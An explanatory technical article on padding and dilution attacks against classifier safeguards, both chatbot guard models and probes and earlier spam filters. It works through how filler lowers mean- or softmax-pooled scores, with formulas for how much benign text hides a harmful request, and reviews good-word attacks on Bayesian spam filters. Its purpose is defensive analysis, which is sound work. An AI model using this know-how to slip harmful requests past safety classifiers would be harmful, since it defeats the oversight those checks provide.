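# Padding and dilution attacks on classifier-based content safeguards

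## How a content classifier turns a text into a decision

A content safeguard is an automatic check on text, such as one that keeps spam out of an inbox, abuse off a forum, or requests for weapon-making instructions away from a chatbot. Many safeguards use a safeguard classifier, a model that scores a text and blocks or flags it when the score passes a threshold. Padding means surrounding a harmful passage with benign text, called filler. It can work because the score usually describes the whole message. As the filler grows, the harmful passage becomes a smaller fraction of the text (the harmful share), and the classifier's score or detection rate may fall, an effect called dilution.

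Suppose someone pastes the minutes of a housing association's annual meeting into a chatbot. The message is 4,000 words long, and nearly all of it is about roof repairs, parking and the choice of a new treasurer. But 40 words between two agenda items, or 1% of the message, ask for instructions to build a weapon.

A safeguard handles this message in four steps. First, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, perhaps 5,000 of them here. The classifier then scores the tokens, giving low scores to those about the roof and the parking and high scores to the fifty or so in the request. Next, a pooling rule combines these scores into one. Fifty high scores barely raise an average over 5,000 tokens, whereas a maximum keeps only the highest score. Finally, the system compares the pooled score with a threshold to decide whether the message passes. *Building Production-Ready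 Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for classifiers that screen prompts to Google's Gemini models, and most of the designs it compares differ in the pooling step.

Some classifiers don't separate these steps. In the language models that *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) analyzes, information from the whole text converges on the last token of the input, and the model produces its label, "safe" or "unsafe", from that position. This is still pooling, but the model learned it in training instead of applying an explicit formula such as an average.

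The operator wants the classifier to follow the multiple instance rule, under which a text counts as harmful if at least one of its parts is harmful. For example, one request for weapon instructions makes a whole message harmful, even if the rest is harmless. Training data often follows this rule without marking which part is harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the safeguards around Anthropic's Claude models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attach one label to each whole exchange between user and assistant, so the classifier has to learn which tokens determine the label.

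Four kinds of classifier appear in the research on dilution. Word-weight filters, the classic tool against spam, learn a weight for each word from past mail and add up the weights of the words in a text. Encoder classifiers, common in toxicity detection, use a neural network to condense a text into a list of numbers, then compute a score from those numbers. Guard models are language models trained or prompted to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Activation probes are small classifiers that take as input the internal activations of the model being protected from misuse. That model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

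A system can run these classifiers at several points. *Guardrail Types*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, lists checks on the user's input, retrieved documents, the model's output, dialogue flow and tool calls. Input and output checks are the most common. The input can be much larger than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory.

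How much filler a classifier processes depends on which parts of the conversation it receives. A classifier that receives only the chatbot's answer doesn't process filler in the prompt. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe does, because it first assesses the prompt and then checks the answer against it in batches of tokens. They had good reason to include the prompt, since an answer in coded language can look harmless without the question, but this also keeps any filler in the prompt in the classifier's input while it judges the answer.

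### Recall, false alarms and the threshold

Two rates describe how well a classifier does at a given threshold. Recall is the percentage of harmful texts that it flags. The false alarm rate is the percentage of benign texts that it flags. An invented day of traffic shows how they behave when harmful messages are rare:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
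| Benign messages | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even with 80% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate, only 80 of the 1,080 flagged messages (about 7%) are harmful. At a 1% false alarm rate, the system would flag 10,000 benign messages to catch the same 80 harmful ones. Raising the threshold moves harmful as well as benign messages from the flagged column to the passed column, so reducing false alarms this way risks lowering recall.

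Operators of large chatbots accept that risk and keep false alarms very low. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Their finished system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long background trial that began in December 2025. That figure includes correct flags, so the false alarm rate was even lower. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the previous generation, reported that its classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older arrangement, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the new design does not account for all of the improvement.

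Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, while a false alarm on a benign question about computer security counted less than a missed attack. They reasoned that the system should almost never block ordinary users, but that an occasional block on a question resembling an attack is tolerable.

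How low the false-alarm rate has to be depends on what happens to a flagged message. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A less capable model answered the flagged requests, so a false alarm lowered the quality of the reply but didn't block it. A first check that uses little compute can also flag harmless messages fairly often if a flag only leads to a second check. In the system of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that used more compute, and only the combined score of the two could lead to a refusal.

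The success of padding depends on how far the original message's score is above the threshold. A threshold that lets nearly every benign message through is high on the scale, so the forty-word request might score above it when sent alone but fall below it after padding lowers the score modestly. Recall measured on short messages doesn't show how large that margin was.

### Dilution, length and truncation

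When a classifier misses the request in the minutes, three different faults could be responsible, and each calls for a different repair.

Dilution occurs when filler reduces the harmful share of a text, so the classifier reads the request but the filler outweighs it. Length can cause a separate problem. A classifier trained on short texts may behave erratically on any long text, whatever its content, because its internal values drift away from those produced in training. Developers have a practical reason to train on short texts, since Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on very long inputs cost 22 times as much. Truncation is the crudest of the three faults. Many classifiers have a fixed input limit, and text beyond it does not affect the score. If the classifier stops at page one, it misses a request on page six because it never reads it, not because filler dilutes it.

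Ordinary tests don't separate the effects of length and dilution, because adding filler to a harmful message both lengthens it and reduces the harmful share of the text. Chen and colleagues separated the two with a control. They first surrounded harmful samples from existing safety benchmarks with Wikipedia text, up to a total of 32,768 words. Average recall fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at the full length. They then repeated the harmful sample, without filler, until it reached the same length, and recall fell from 85% to 68%. The second series removes dilution but keeps length, so if the two effects simply add up, length accounts for roughly a third of the loss and dilution for most of the rest. The split is rough because a text made of dozens of copies of one request is unusual, and the repetition may help the classifier as much as the length hurts it. Still, the gap between 25% and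 68% is too wide for length alone to explain.

All three faults appear together in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026). The system tested, kNNGuard, scores a new prompt by its nearest neighbours in a small bank of labelled examples, fifty benign and fifty harmful. One branch compares a language model's activations, and the other compares the output of a small text encoder. Ronchetti measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On a content-safety benchmark, the activation branch scored 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000.

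Replacing the short examples in the bank with long ones raised that second figure to 0.722. The prompts did not change, so this part of the loss came from the mismatch in length. Taking a reading every 256 tokens, instead of only once at the end, raised the figure further, to 0.828. Ronchetti attributes the second gain to dilution, but these prompts are a weak test of that because they were long without any padding, and the harmful topic was detectable in their first, middle and last parts.

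The effect of truncation depends on where in the text the evidence lies. Truncation did little harm on this benchmark because the prompts were harmful throughout, so the opening was as telling as any other part. The text encoder stopped at 256 tokens and still outperformed the activation branch on the long prompts. On a different task, truncation removed text the encoder needed. The system had to check whether an answer agreed with a source document, and the document came first, so for every input of more than 1,000 tokens the encoder reached its limit before the question or the answer. Removing the limit did not fix that branch, which did no better than chance on short inputs either.

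### What an attacker has to achieve

An attacker who gets the minutes past the classifier still needs the protected model to comply, and that model has its own training to refuse harmful requests. It may detect the forty words and refuse, or it may summarise the meeting and miss them. Dilution, as used here, concerns only the classifier's score, not whether the protected model complies.

Some long prompts target the protected model rather than the classifier. In many-shot jailbreaking, one of the attacks Chen and colleagues used to test their guard models, the prompt contains a long run of harmful demonstrations before the real question, in the hope that the model will continue the pattern. Such a prompt contains little benign text, so dilution is a poor explanation if a classifier misses it.

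The attacker also needs a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues accounted for this when they paid outsiders to attack their safeguards. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. About 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours produced one such vulnerability in the finished system. That result covers attacks of every kind, so it does not separately measure resistance to padding.

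Disguising a request and its reply tends to make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for two attacks that broke a request into fragments and had the model garble its reply. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Plain padding leaves the request in ordinary words, and there is no reason to assume that it reduces accuracy as much.

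Repeated attempts can also cost money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. As of September 2026, it charged only in the categories where its false alarm rates were lowest, because elsewhere it would bill too many people who had done nothing wrong.

The person who submits the text is not always the attacker. In its documentation for Prompt Shields, a screening service, Microsoft distinguishes attacks that users type into their own prompts from attacks that a third party plants in a document or an email. In the second case, the user may not know about the attack, and the filler is the document that the user wanted the model to read.

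Harmful content is often diluted without an attacker. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) lists forum threads, multi-turn conversations, retrieved documents and the large text collections that developers clean before training as places where a harmful passage can appear within a long text. A moderator who submits a thread of three hundred comments as a single text dilutes the one abusive comment as much as a spammer could. Chen and colleagues point out that harmful content can also be diluted in a model's output, because reasoning models write thousands of words of intermediate working and a harmful passage may appear anywhere in it. Some developers now test for this. *AprielGuard* (2025), the report on a guard model of that name, describes a benchmark built from long benign material in which the harmful content is sparse and, in the conversations,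 may come at the beginning, in the middle or near the end.

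## What benign text does to a summed, averaged or maximum score

The amount of filler needed to hide a harmful passage depends on the pooling rule. Suppose a text contains k harmful tokens that each score h, and m filler tokens that each score b. Its length is n = k + m tokens, and the classifier flags it if the pooled score reaches a threshold t. Real scores vary from token to token, so h and b stand for averages.

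The algebra also depends on the harmful tokens keeping the same scores when filler is added. This is true for a filter with fixed word weights, but only roughly true for language models, where the activations at each token depend on the text before it.

### Sum

A summed score is kh + mb, so the effect of filler depends on the sign of b, the average weight of a filler word. If b is negative, adding filler lowers the total on average, without limit. Suppose a harmful passage contributes 20 points, the threshold is 5, and b is −0.05. Then 300 words of filler bring the total down to the threshold, and another 300 bring it to −10. A passage that contributes more points needs more filler, but enough filler will still bring the total below the threshold.

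If b is positive, the total rises with length instead, and a long enough benign text triggers the classifier. Padding doesn't help an attacker in that case, but a plain sum with a fixed threshold is useless on long texts.

Negative weights make sense if a message is all of one kind, because each ordinary word is then some evidence that the whole message is ordinary. But they conflict with the multiple instance rule. A sum subtracts points for the paragraphs about roof repairs in the housing association's minutes, even though those paragraphs are no evidence that the request for weapon instructions is harmless.

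### Mean

Dividing the sum by the length gives the mean, which can be rearranged as:

mean = b + (k/n)(h − b)

The fraction k/n is the harmful share, so the mean falls in a straight line as the harmful share falls. It drops below the threshold, and the text passes, once

n > k(h − b)/(t − b)

With k = 100, h = 0.9, b = 0.1 and t = 0.5, the limit is 100 × 0.8/0.4 = 200 tokens. Adding 100 tokens of filler to the 100-token passage brings the score exactly to the threshold, and one more token brings it below. In the minutes, where about 50 of 5,000 tokens are harmful, the same token scores give a mean of 0.108, compared with 0.1 without the request.

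Unlike the sum, the mean levels off as an attacker adds filler, approaching b but never falling below it. If b is above the threshold, padding never succeeds, but the classifier would also flag the filler by itself. If b is just under the threshold, the attacker needs more filler. At b = 0.4, the limit in the example rises from 200 tokens to 500.

An operator could try to exploit the floor by setting the threshold just above b. At t = 0.2 the limit rises to 800 tokens, and a threshold of 0.105 would catch even the request in the minutes. But b varies between benign texts. If minutes average 0.10 and a leaflet about medicines averages 0.15, these two harmless documents differ by 0.05, six times the 0.008 that the request adds.

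*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), a paper on machine learning from labels on whole groups of items, calls the mean "definitely a bad" way to combine the scores of individual items, though it allows that averaging could work on the lists of numbers from which a network later computes a score. If that score is a weighted sum of the numbers, averaging the lists first gives the same result as averaging the scores. A more complex final step may respond more strongly to a small harmful share than a linear one would. Still, as filler is added, the averaged list approaches that of the filler, and any score that varies smoothly with the list approaches the filler's score too.

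### Softmax-weighted mean

A softmax-weighted mean gives high-scoring tokens more weight than low-scoring ones. Each token's weight is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is its score and T is a temperature that the designer sets or training fixes. The weights add up to one. Let g be the gap between the scores of harmful and filler tokens, divided by the temperature. A harmful token then weighs e^g times as much as a filler token, and all the harmful tokens together hold this fraction of the weight:

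w = 1/(1 + (m/k)e^(−g))

At g = 4, one harmful token weighs as much as about 55 filler tokens, so a passage of 100 harmful tokens holds more than half the weight until the filler reaches about 5,460 tokens. If the weighted values are again 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled score at that point is 0.5. A plain mean falls to 0.5 after 100 tokens of filler. The long benign prompts that Kramár and colleagues used for testing averaged more than 900,000 tokens. With 900,000 tokens of filler, the harmful passage holds about 0.6% of the weight and the pooled score is 0.105, compared with 0.1 for filler alone.

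Softmax weighting therefore delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. For the harmful tokens to keep half the weight, the gap g must be at least the natural logarithm of m/k, which is 9.1 for 100 harmful tokens among 900,000. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the tolerable filler by about 2.7. But a trained classifier has a limited gap, so an attacker or an ordinary user can still dilute the score by adding more text.

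Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved a general version of this result. If all scores lie within a fixed range of width δ, no single item among n can hold more than e^(δ/T)/n of the weight. In the proof, the numerator of the softmax fraction is one term, which cannot exceed the largest value allowed. The denominator adds up n terms, each at least the smallest value allowed, so it grows in proportion to n.

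They also measured the range of scores in the attention heads of two Gemma language models, which use the same softmax formula to set how much each token draws on the others. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average range was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. At 5.7, one token can hold at most about 7% of the weight in a text of that length. Even if a hundred harmful tokens scored at the very top of the range and all the filler at the very bottom, about 30,000 tokens of filler would halve the harmful tokens' weight. But heads varied widely, and at the widest range in the smaller model, 14.8, the same dilution would take about 260 million tokens, far more than any real prompt contains. The theorem therefore guarantees dilution eventually, but the amount of filler needed depends on the gap in scores that a particular classifier has learned.

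The temperature matters as much as the gap. In a card game in *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026), a hand-built attention layer had to decide whether any two cards on the table completed a set with a card in hand. The layer made errors at 48 cards or more when its temperature was tuned for tables of 8 cards, and at 256 or more when it was tuned for 32. When Mohsenvand lowered the temperature in step with the logarithm of the number of card pairs, the layer was right on every deal up to 364 cards, the largest size tried. No part of the layer was trained, so the fixed temperature alone explains the errors.

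Some classifiers called "softmax" are closer to a plain mean than the name suggests. The softmax probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) divides scores by a temperature of 5. This shrinks a raw gap of 4 between harmful and filler tokens to 0.8, so 100 harmful tokens lose half their weight after about 223 tokens of filler, compared with 5,460 without the division. Applying softmax to probabilities without rescaling them has the same effect, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and no token can then weigh more than about 2.7 times as much as another.

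Attention probes learn one set of numbers that determines how much each token counts (its weight) and another that determines how harmful it looks (its value). In the formula above, g then measures only the gap in weight scores, and it can be negative if the probe gives more weight to certain harmless words than to the harmful ones. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, a suspicious word had a high value but milder words nearby received most of the weight, so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes even though it was not especially long.

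Another rule, log-sum-exp pooling, gives nearly the mean when its parameter r is small and nearly the maximum when r is large. *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (2016) defines it as raising e to the power of r times each score, averaging the results, taking the logarithm and dividing by r. With the token scores and threshold used for the mean, the passage goes unflagged once the text exceeds about 249 tokens at r = 1, 5,560 at r = 10 and 298,000 at r = 20.

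### Maximum

Filler cannot lower a maximum score. The highest-scoring passage stays in the text whatever an attacker adds, so a passage that exceeds the threshold alone still exceeds it in a document of any length. This is why Kramár and colleagues replaced softmax weighting with a maximum in one of their designs. The maximum also matches the multiple instance rule, since one high-scoring part is enough to flag the whole text.

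Taking the maximum score causes more false alarms on longer benign texts, because each extra part is another chance for a harmless sentence to score high by accident, and one high score is enough to set the maximum. To keep the false alarm rate constant, an operator has to raise the threshold as texts get longer, and the classifier then misses harmful passages with weaker scores.

To illustrate the size of this effect, suppose a classifier separately scores each of the 64 chunks in a text. Benign scores follow a normal distribution, and scores vary independently between chunks. A single harmful chunk has an expected score 4 standard deviations above the benign average, with the same random variation as the others. The operator allows false alarms on 1% of benign texts.

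For a text of one chunk, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average benign score flags 1% of benign texts and catches the harmful chunk about 95% of the time. At the same threshold, about 47% of benign texts with 64 chunks would set off at least one alarm. To keep that rate at 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold to 3.60 standard deviations, which each benign chunk exceeds with a probability of only 0.0157% (0.999843^64 ≈ 0.99). The classifier then catches the harmful chunk about 65% of the time.

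Averaging the 64 scores does far worse. It divides the harmful chunk's effect by 64, from 4 to 0.0625, but divides the standard deviation only by 8, the square root of 64, from 1 to 0.125. The harmful chunk therefore raises the mean by half a standard deviation, and the classifier catches it about 3% of the time.

| Chunks in the text | Threshold for the maximum | Caught by the maximum | Caught by the mean |
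|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 95% | 95% |
| 64 | 3.60 | 65% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 40% | 1.4% |

Recall falls faster as benign text is added when the limit on false alarms is stricter. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the refusal rate at which Anthropic's researchers set their thresholds, the maximum catches the harmful chunk 82% of the time in a one-chunk text and 43% of the time among 64 chunks. A stronger signal restores recall, but the mean requires a much larger increase than the maximum. To catch 95% of harmful texts at 1% false alarms with the maximum, the harmful chunk must score 5.2 standard deviations above average among 64 chunks and 5.9 among 1,000, compared with 32 and 126 with the mean.

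Real chunks break both assumptions. Chunks of one document resemble each other, so a pharmacology textbook may score fairly high on every page. This shared variation helps the maximum because it leaves fewer independent chances for a false alarm. It hurts the mean, since averaging cannot remove it. If every pair of chunks had a correlation of just 0.1, the mean's 3% would fall to 1.6%.

Benign scores may also have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, which would cause more false alarms when the maximum is used. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few technical terms could set off probes on harmless biology questions. The paper attributes this to the pooling rule as well as the data, because earlier probes raised false alarms even after training on plenty of benign scientific text. An operator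 should therefore set the threshold using scores from real long benign documents, not a normal curve.

### What statistics says about one strong signal

Statisticians had already faced the same choice in problems such as finding the few genes that respond to a disease among thousands of measurements. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compared a test that adds up squared measurements with one that takes the largest. When only one of p measurements contains a real effect, the sum of squares needs an effect of at least about p^(1/4) standard deviations to detect it, while the maximum needs about √(2 log p). For a million measurements, these are about 32 and 5.3. A plain average does worse than either, because the effect it needs grows with √p, which is 1,000 in this case. These growth rates omit constants, so they are a poor guide to a text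 with a few dozen chunks, but they show why the gap in the table widens with length.

The advantage of the maximum depends on how few parts are harmful. Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that, when the number of measurements p is very large, the maximum is the best possible test if no more than about p^(1/4) of them contain an effect. The sum of squares is essentially the best if at least about √p do. In a text of 10,000 parts, those limits would be 10 and 100 harmful parts.

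In cases between those that suit a sum and those that suit a maximum, a method called higher criticism does better than both. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed it from an anecdote of the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes that comparison at many levels. At each one, it counts the scores that exceed the level, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides the difference by its expected variation. The a final score is the largest result. The method suits harm spread over many weakly suspicious chunks, rather than the single request in the minutes.

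Donoho and Jin also tested a modified sum, Fisher's method, which converts each score into the probability of a result that extreme arising by chance, then adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. This gives extreme scores more influence, but the method still fails in very large samples when fewer than about √n of the n parts are raised, each by no more than √(2 log n). The extra influence is too small to make up for the number of ordinary parts in the total.

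### Averaging before taking the maximum

These results don't use the fact that a harmful passage's tokens are usually next to each other. A classifier can use it by averaging scores over a short window, which smooths out isolated high scores, and then taking the maximum over all windows. According to *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011), raised scores can be weaker by a factor of roughly the square root of their number and still be detectable if they are adjacent rather than scattered. For a hundred adjacent tokens, each score could be raised by about a tenth as much, if the random errors in the scores are independent.

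The rolling-mean probe of McKenzie and colleagues works this way, with windows of 40 tokens. Filler outside the highest-scoring window has no effect on the score, and the window's size limits how much filler inside it can dilute the score. With the values used earlier (0.9, 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5), a harmful passage needs at least 20 tokens to bring a window's average up to the threshold. Kramár and colleagues describe a related rule that takes the highest value of a running average in which each new token counts for half. Four harmful tokens in a row move that average fifteen sixteenths of the way from the filler's score to the harmful one.

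The right window length depends on the length of the passage, which nobody knows in advance. The usual solution in statistics is the scan statistic, which scores every window of every length and takes the maximum. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) describes it as the standard tool for finding a signal at an unknown place in a sequence.

*Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and Walther, 2011) showed that scanning windows of different lengths with a single threshold is optimal only for the shortest signals. A sequence of 10,000 tokens contains 10,000 separate windows of one token but only four of 2,500. The short windows have so many more chances to produce a high score by chance that they determine the threshold, which is then much higher than the long windows need. Chan and Walther describe two fixes, which are to subtract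 a larger penalty from shorter windows or to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. A safeguard that combines paragraph-sized and page-sized windows would need a similar correction.

He and colleagues averaged the eight highest-scoring windows instead of keeping only the highest. Each window covers 16 tokens and begins one token after the previous one, so eight neighbouring windows span 23 tokens, and a harmful passage of that length can fill all eight. Once a text has at least eight windows, filler cannot lower this score either, because a new window can only displace a lower-scoring one from the top eight. But a single high-scoring window has only an eighth of the weight in the average, so the score is less sensitive to very short harmful passages.

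### Training with one rule and deciding with another

One reason to use a mean despite this arithmetic is that it can make training more effective. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, trained networks to recognise sounds such as car horns in ten-second recordings, with labels that said which sounds occurred but not when. Under a maximum, each training example corrects only the moment that scored highest, so the network learns little from the rest. Average pooling was better than the maximum at recognising which sounds were present, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed sounds and false detections) of 50.0 against 45.3.

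The ranking varies between studies. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that the maximum beat the mean in all twelve comparisons on a different task, detecting invented facts in language models' answers. The average advantage was 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUROC on four question-answering benchmarks. Neither study padded its test data, so both mainly show how well models learn with each rule.

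A designer can also train with a soft rule and switch to the maximum afterwards. Mohsenvand trained a network with soft counting to find the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16. At 4,096 items, it was right only 42% of the time. Replacing the soft comparison with a hard one, without retraining, gave at least 99.96% accuracy at every size. The soft pooling had caused the errors, since the network had already learned the correct comparisons.

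Veličković and colleagues warn that switching to a maximum can backfire, because a trained network sometimes gives the highest score to the wrong item and the maximum ignores all the others. For a safeguard, the wrong item would be a harmless phrase in a long document. Kramár and colleagues had this problem with some of their probes, which caught nearly all attacks in long prompts after such a switch but flagged many more benign ones.

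The table compares the four basic rules. Every row except the one for the sum uses the passage of 100 harmful tokens as its example, with values of 0.9 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Rule | Pooled score | Effect of more filler | Filler that brings the example to the threshold | Risk on long benign texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | kh + mb | Falls without limit if b is negative | 300 words (20 points, threshold 5, −0.05 per word) | Constant false alarms if b is positive |
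| Mean | b + (k/n)(h − b) | Falls towards b and levels off | 100 tokens | False alarms if the text's average exceeds the threshold |
| Softmax-weighted mean | b + w(h − b) | Falls towards b, but later | About 5,460 tokens at g = 4 | Lies between those of the mean and the maximum |
| Maximum | Highest single score | Never falls | No amount | More false alarms with every added part, unless the threshold rises |

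## Spam filters and the good word attack

In the early 2000s, many mail systems adopted filters that assigned weights to individual words. Spammers soon began padding their messages with "good words", which are common in legitimate mail but rare in spam. Researchers call this a good word attack.

### How a naive Bayes filter weighs words

The most popular of these filters used a method called naive Bayes. From past mail, the filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. The logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies is the word's weight, and a new message gets this score:

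score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over the words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term reflects the proportion of mail that is spam. Each word then raises the score if it is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, and lowers it if it is less common.

Suppose "refinance" occurs in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate messages, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. "Treasurer" occurs in 0.1% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate messages, so its weight is about −1.4. If half of all mail is spam, the first term is zero. A message with three words like "refinance" then scores 9, or odds of about 8,000 to 1 that it is spam. Adding seven words like "treasurer" lowers the score by 9.7, and the odds fall to about 1 to 2. The three suspicious words keep their weights, but the filter now rates the message as probably legitimate.

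The method is called naive because it treats words as occurring independently within spam and within legitimate mail. It therefore counts the seven words as seven separate pieces of evidence. In real mail, a message that mentions a treasurer is likely to mention a budget and a meeting too, so the later words add little evidence to the first. In a padded message, the seven words are not evidence that the mail is legitimate, because the spammer chose them.

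### The dispute over random words

At first, experts disagreed about whether padding worked. The programmer Paul Graham, who had done much to popularise Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that spammers would rarely find the right words to add. The words that best mark a person's mail as legitimate are the names of friends and the vocabulary of a job, which differ between recipients. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) listed only two ways to get past such a filter, adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both, but Graham's filter still had a success rate of over 99.7%.

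*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) points out that companies took sides on whether added words defeated Bayesian filters according to what they sold. Two vendors of other kinds of filter claimed that they did, while a vendor of a Bayesian filter claimed that they had little effect. John Graham-Cumming worked on a Bayesian filter, POPFile, and had tested it in 2004. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He had more success when he could learn which copies had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that got the spam delivered, but he considered the method impractical and easy to block by cutting off the feedback.

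In the same year, Wittel and Wu got a different result in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on mail drawn from 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then added 10 to 400 words to one very short advertisement that both filters caught, making 1,000 random variants at each length. One series used words from a dictionary, and the other used common English words.

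CRM114 caught every variant, and the common words tended to raise its scores. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure, did much worse. With 100 common words, it passed 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate and marked the rest as unsure. With 100 dictionary words, it passed none but marked 978 as unsure, and with 400 it passed 858. Adding the original advertisement to the training data helped only a little. SpamBayes then passed 735 variants with 100 common words, but still passed all 1,000 with 200.

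This experiment is weak evidence about spam in general, since every variant came from the same message. That message also had almost no header information (the sender, route and other technical details that accompany an email). Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers, as Graham-Cumming notes, so SpamBayes had unusually little evidence of spam to set against the added words. He also reports that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, but Wittel and Wu's counts show that 50 words made the filter unsure about 984 variants and that it passed none as legitimate. Whether that counts as a success for the spammer depends on what the user does with uncertain mail.

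### Half a million Hotmail messages

A much larger study, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, followed in 2005. Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate, and tested their filters on 10,000 later messages to different users. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word weights, but naive Bayes calculates each weight from that word's frequencies, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail.

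Each filter's threshold was set so that it flagged 10% of legitimate mail. This false alarm rate is high, partly because users had mislabelled some messages. In a brief test at 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to good words, as one would expect, since raising the threshold leaves blocked spam closer to the cutoff.

To measure that margin, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 point above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The table shows how many words this takes, as estimated from typical word weights rather than by sending padded messages.

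| Choice of words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Score rises | Score rises |
| Common English words | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Words frequent in ordinary text relative to spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| Good words found with about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Good words found with about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

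Random dictionary words raised a message's spam score by an average of 1 point for every 132 words in the naive Bayes filter and every 555 in the other filter. By 2004 most email was spam, and many spam messages already contained random words, so the filters had learned to treat an arbitrary word as slight evidence of spam. Common English words had negative weights, but these were so small that a spammer would usually need more than a thousand such words to get a message through.

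An attacker could choose better words without access to the filter, but the best word list depended on the filter. Getting spam past naive Bayes took 112 words from a list based on news articles, or 257 from one based on internet discussion groups. Against maximum entropy, the news list took 735 words and the discussion group list took 149. An attacker who could send test messages and see the filter's decisions could find out which words worked, and needed 29 or fewer with the longest series of tests.

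The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, so a test on unpadded messages would have favoured it, but nine added words were enough to defeat it. Some of its weights were very large. The word it treated as the strongest sign of legitimate mail was worth −0.63 points, nearly two thirds of the margin, compared with −0.13 for the equivalent word in naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

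These results largely settle the earlier dispute. Graham-Cumming was right about random words, at least for filters trained on plenty of them. Graham's argument about personal vocabulary doesn't apply to the Hotmail experiment, because Lowd and Meek had too few labelled messages per user to train personal filters and trained one for everybody. Such a filter treats the vocabulary of mail in general as innocent, and an attacker can approximate that vocabulary from public text. Most chatbot safeguards are also shared by all users, so they lack the protection Graham described.

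### Retraining on padded mail

Of the defences Lowd and Meek considered, they found only frequent retraining effective, because words that spammers overuse soon stop being good words. A filter could look for long lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can use ordinary prose that contains the same words. The filter could also give inconsistent answers to hinder anyone testing it, but an attacker can send more tests and average the results, while ordinary users suffer the extra errors.

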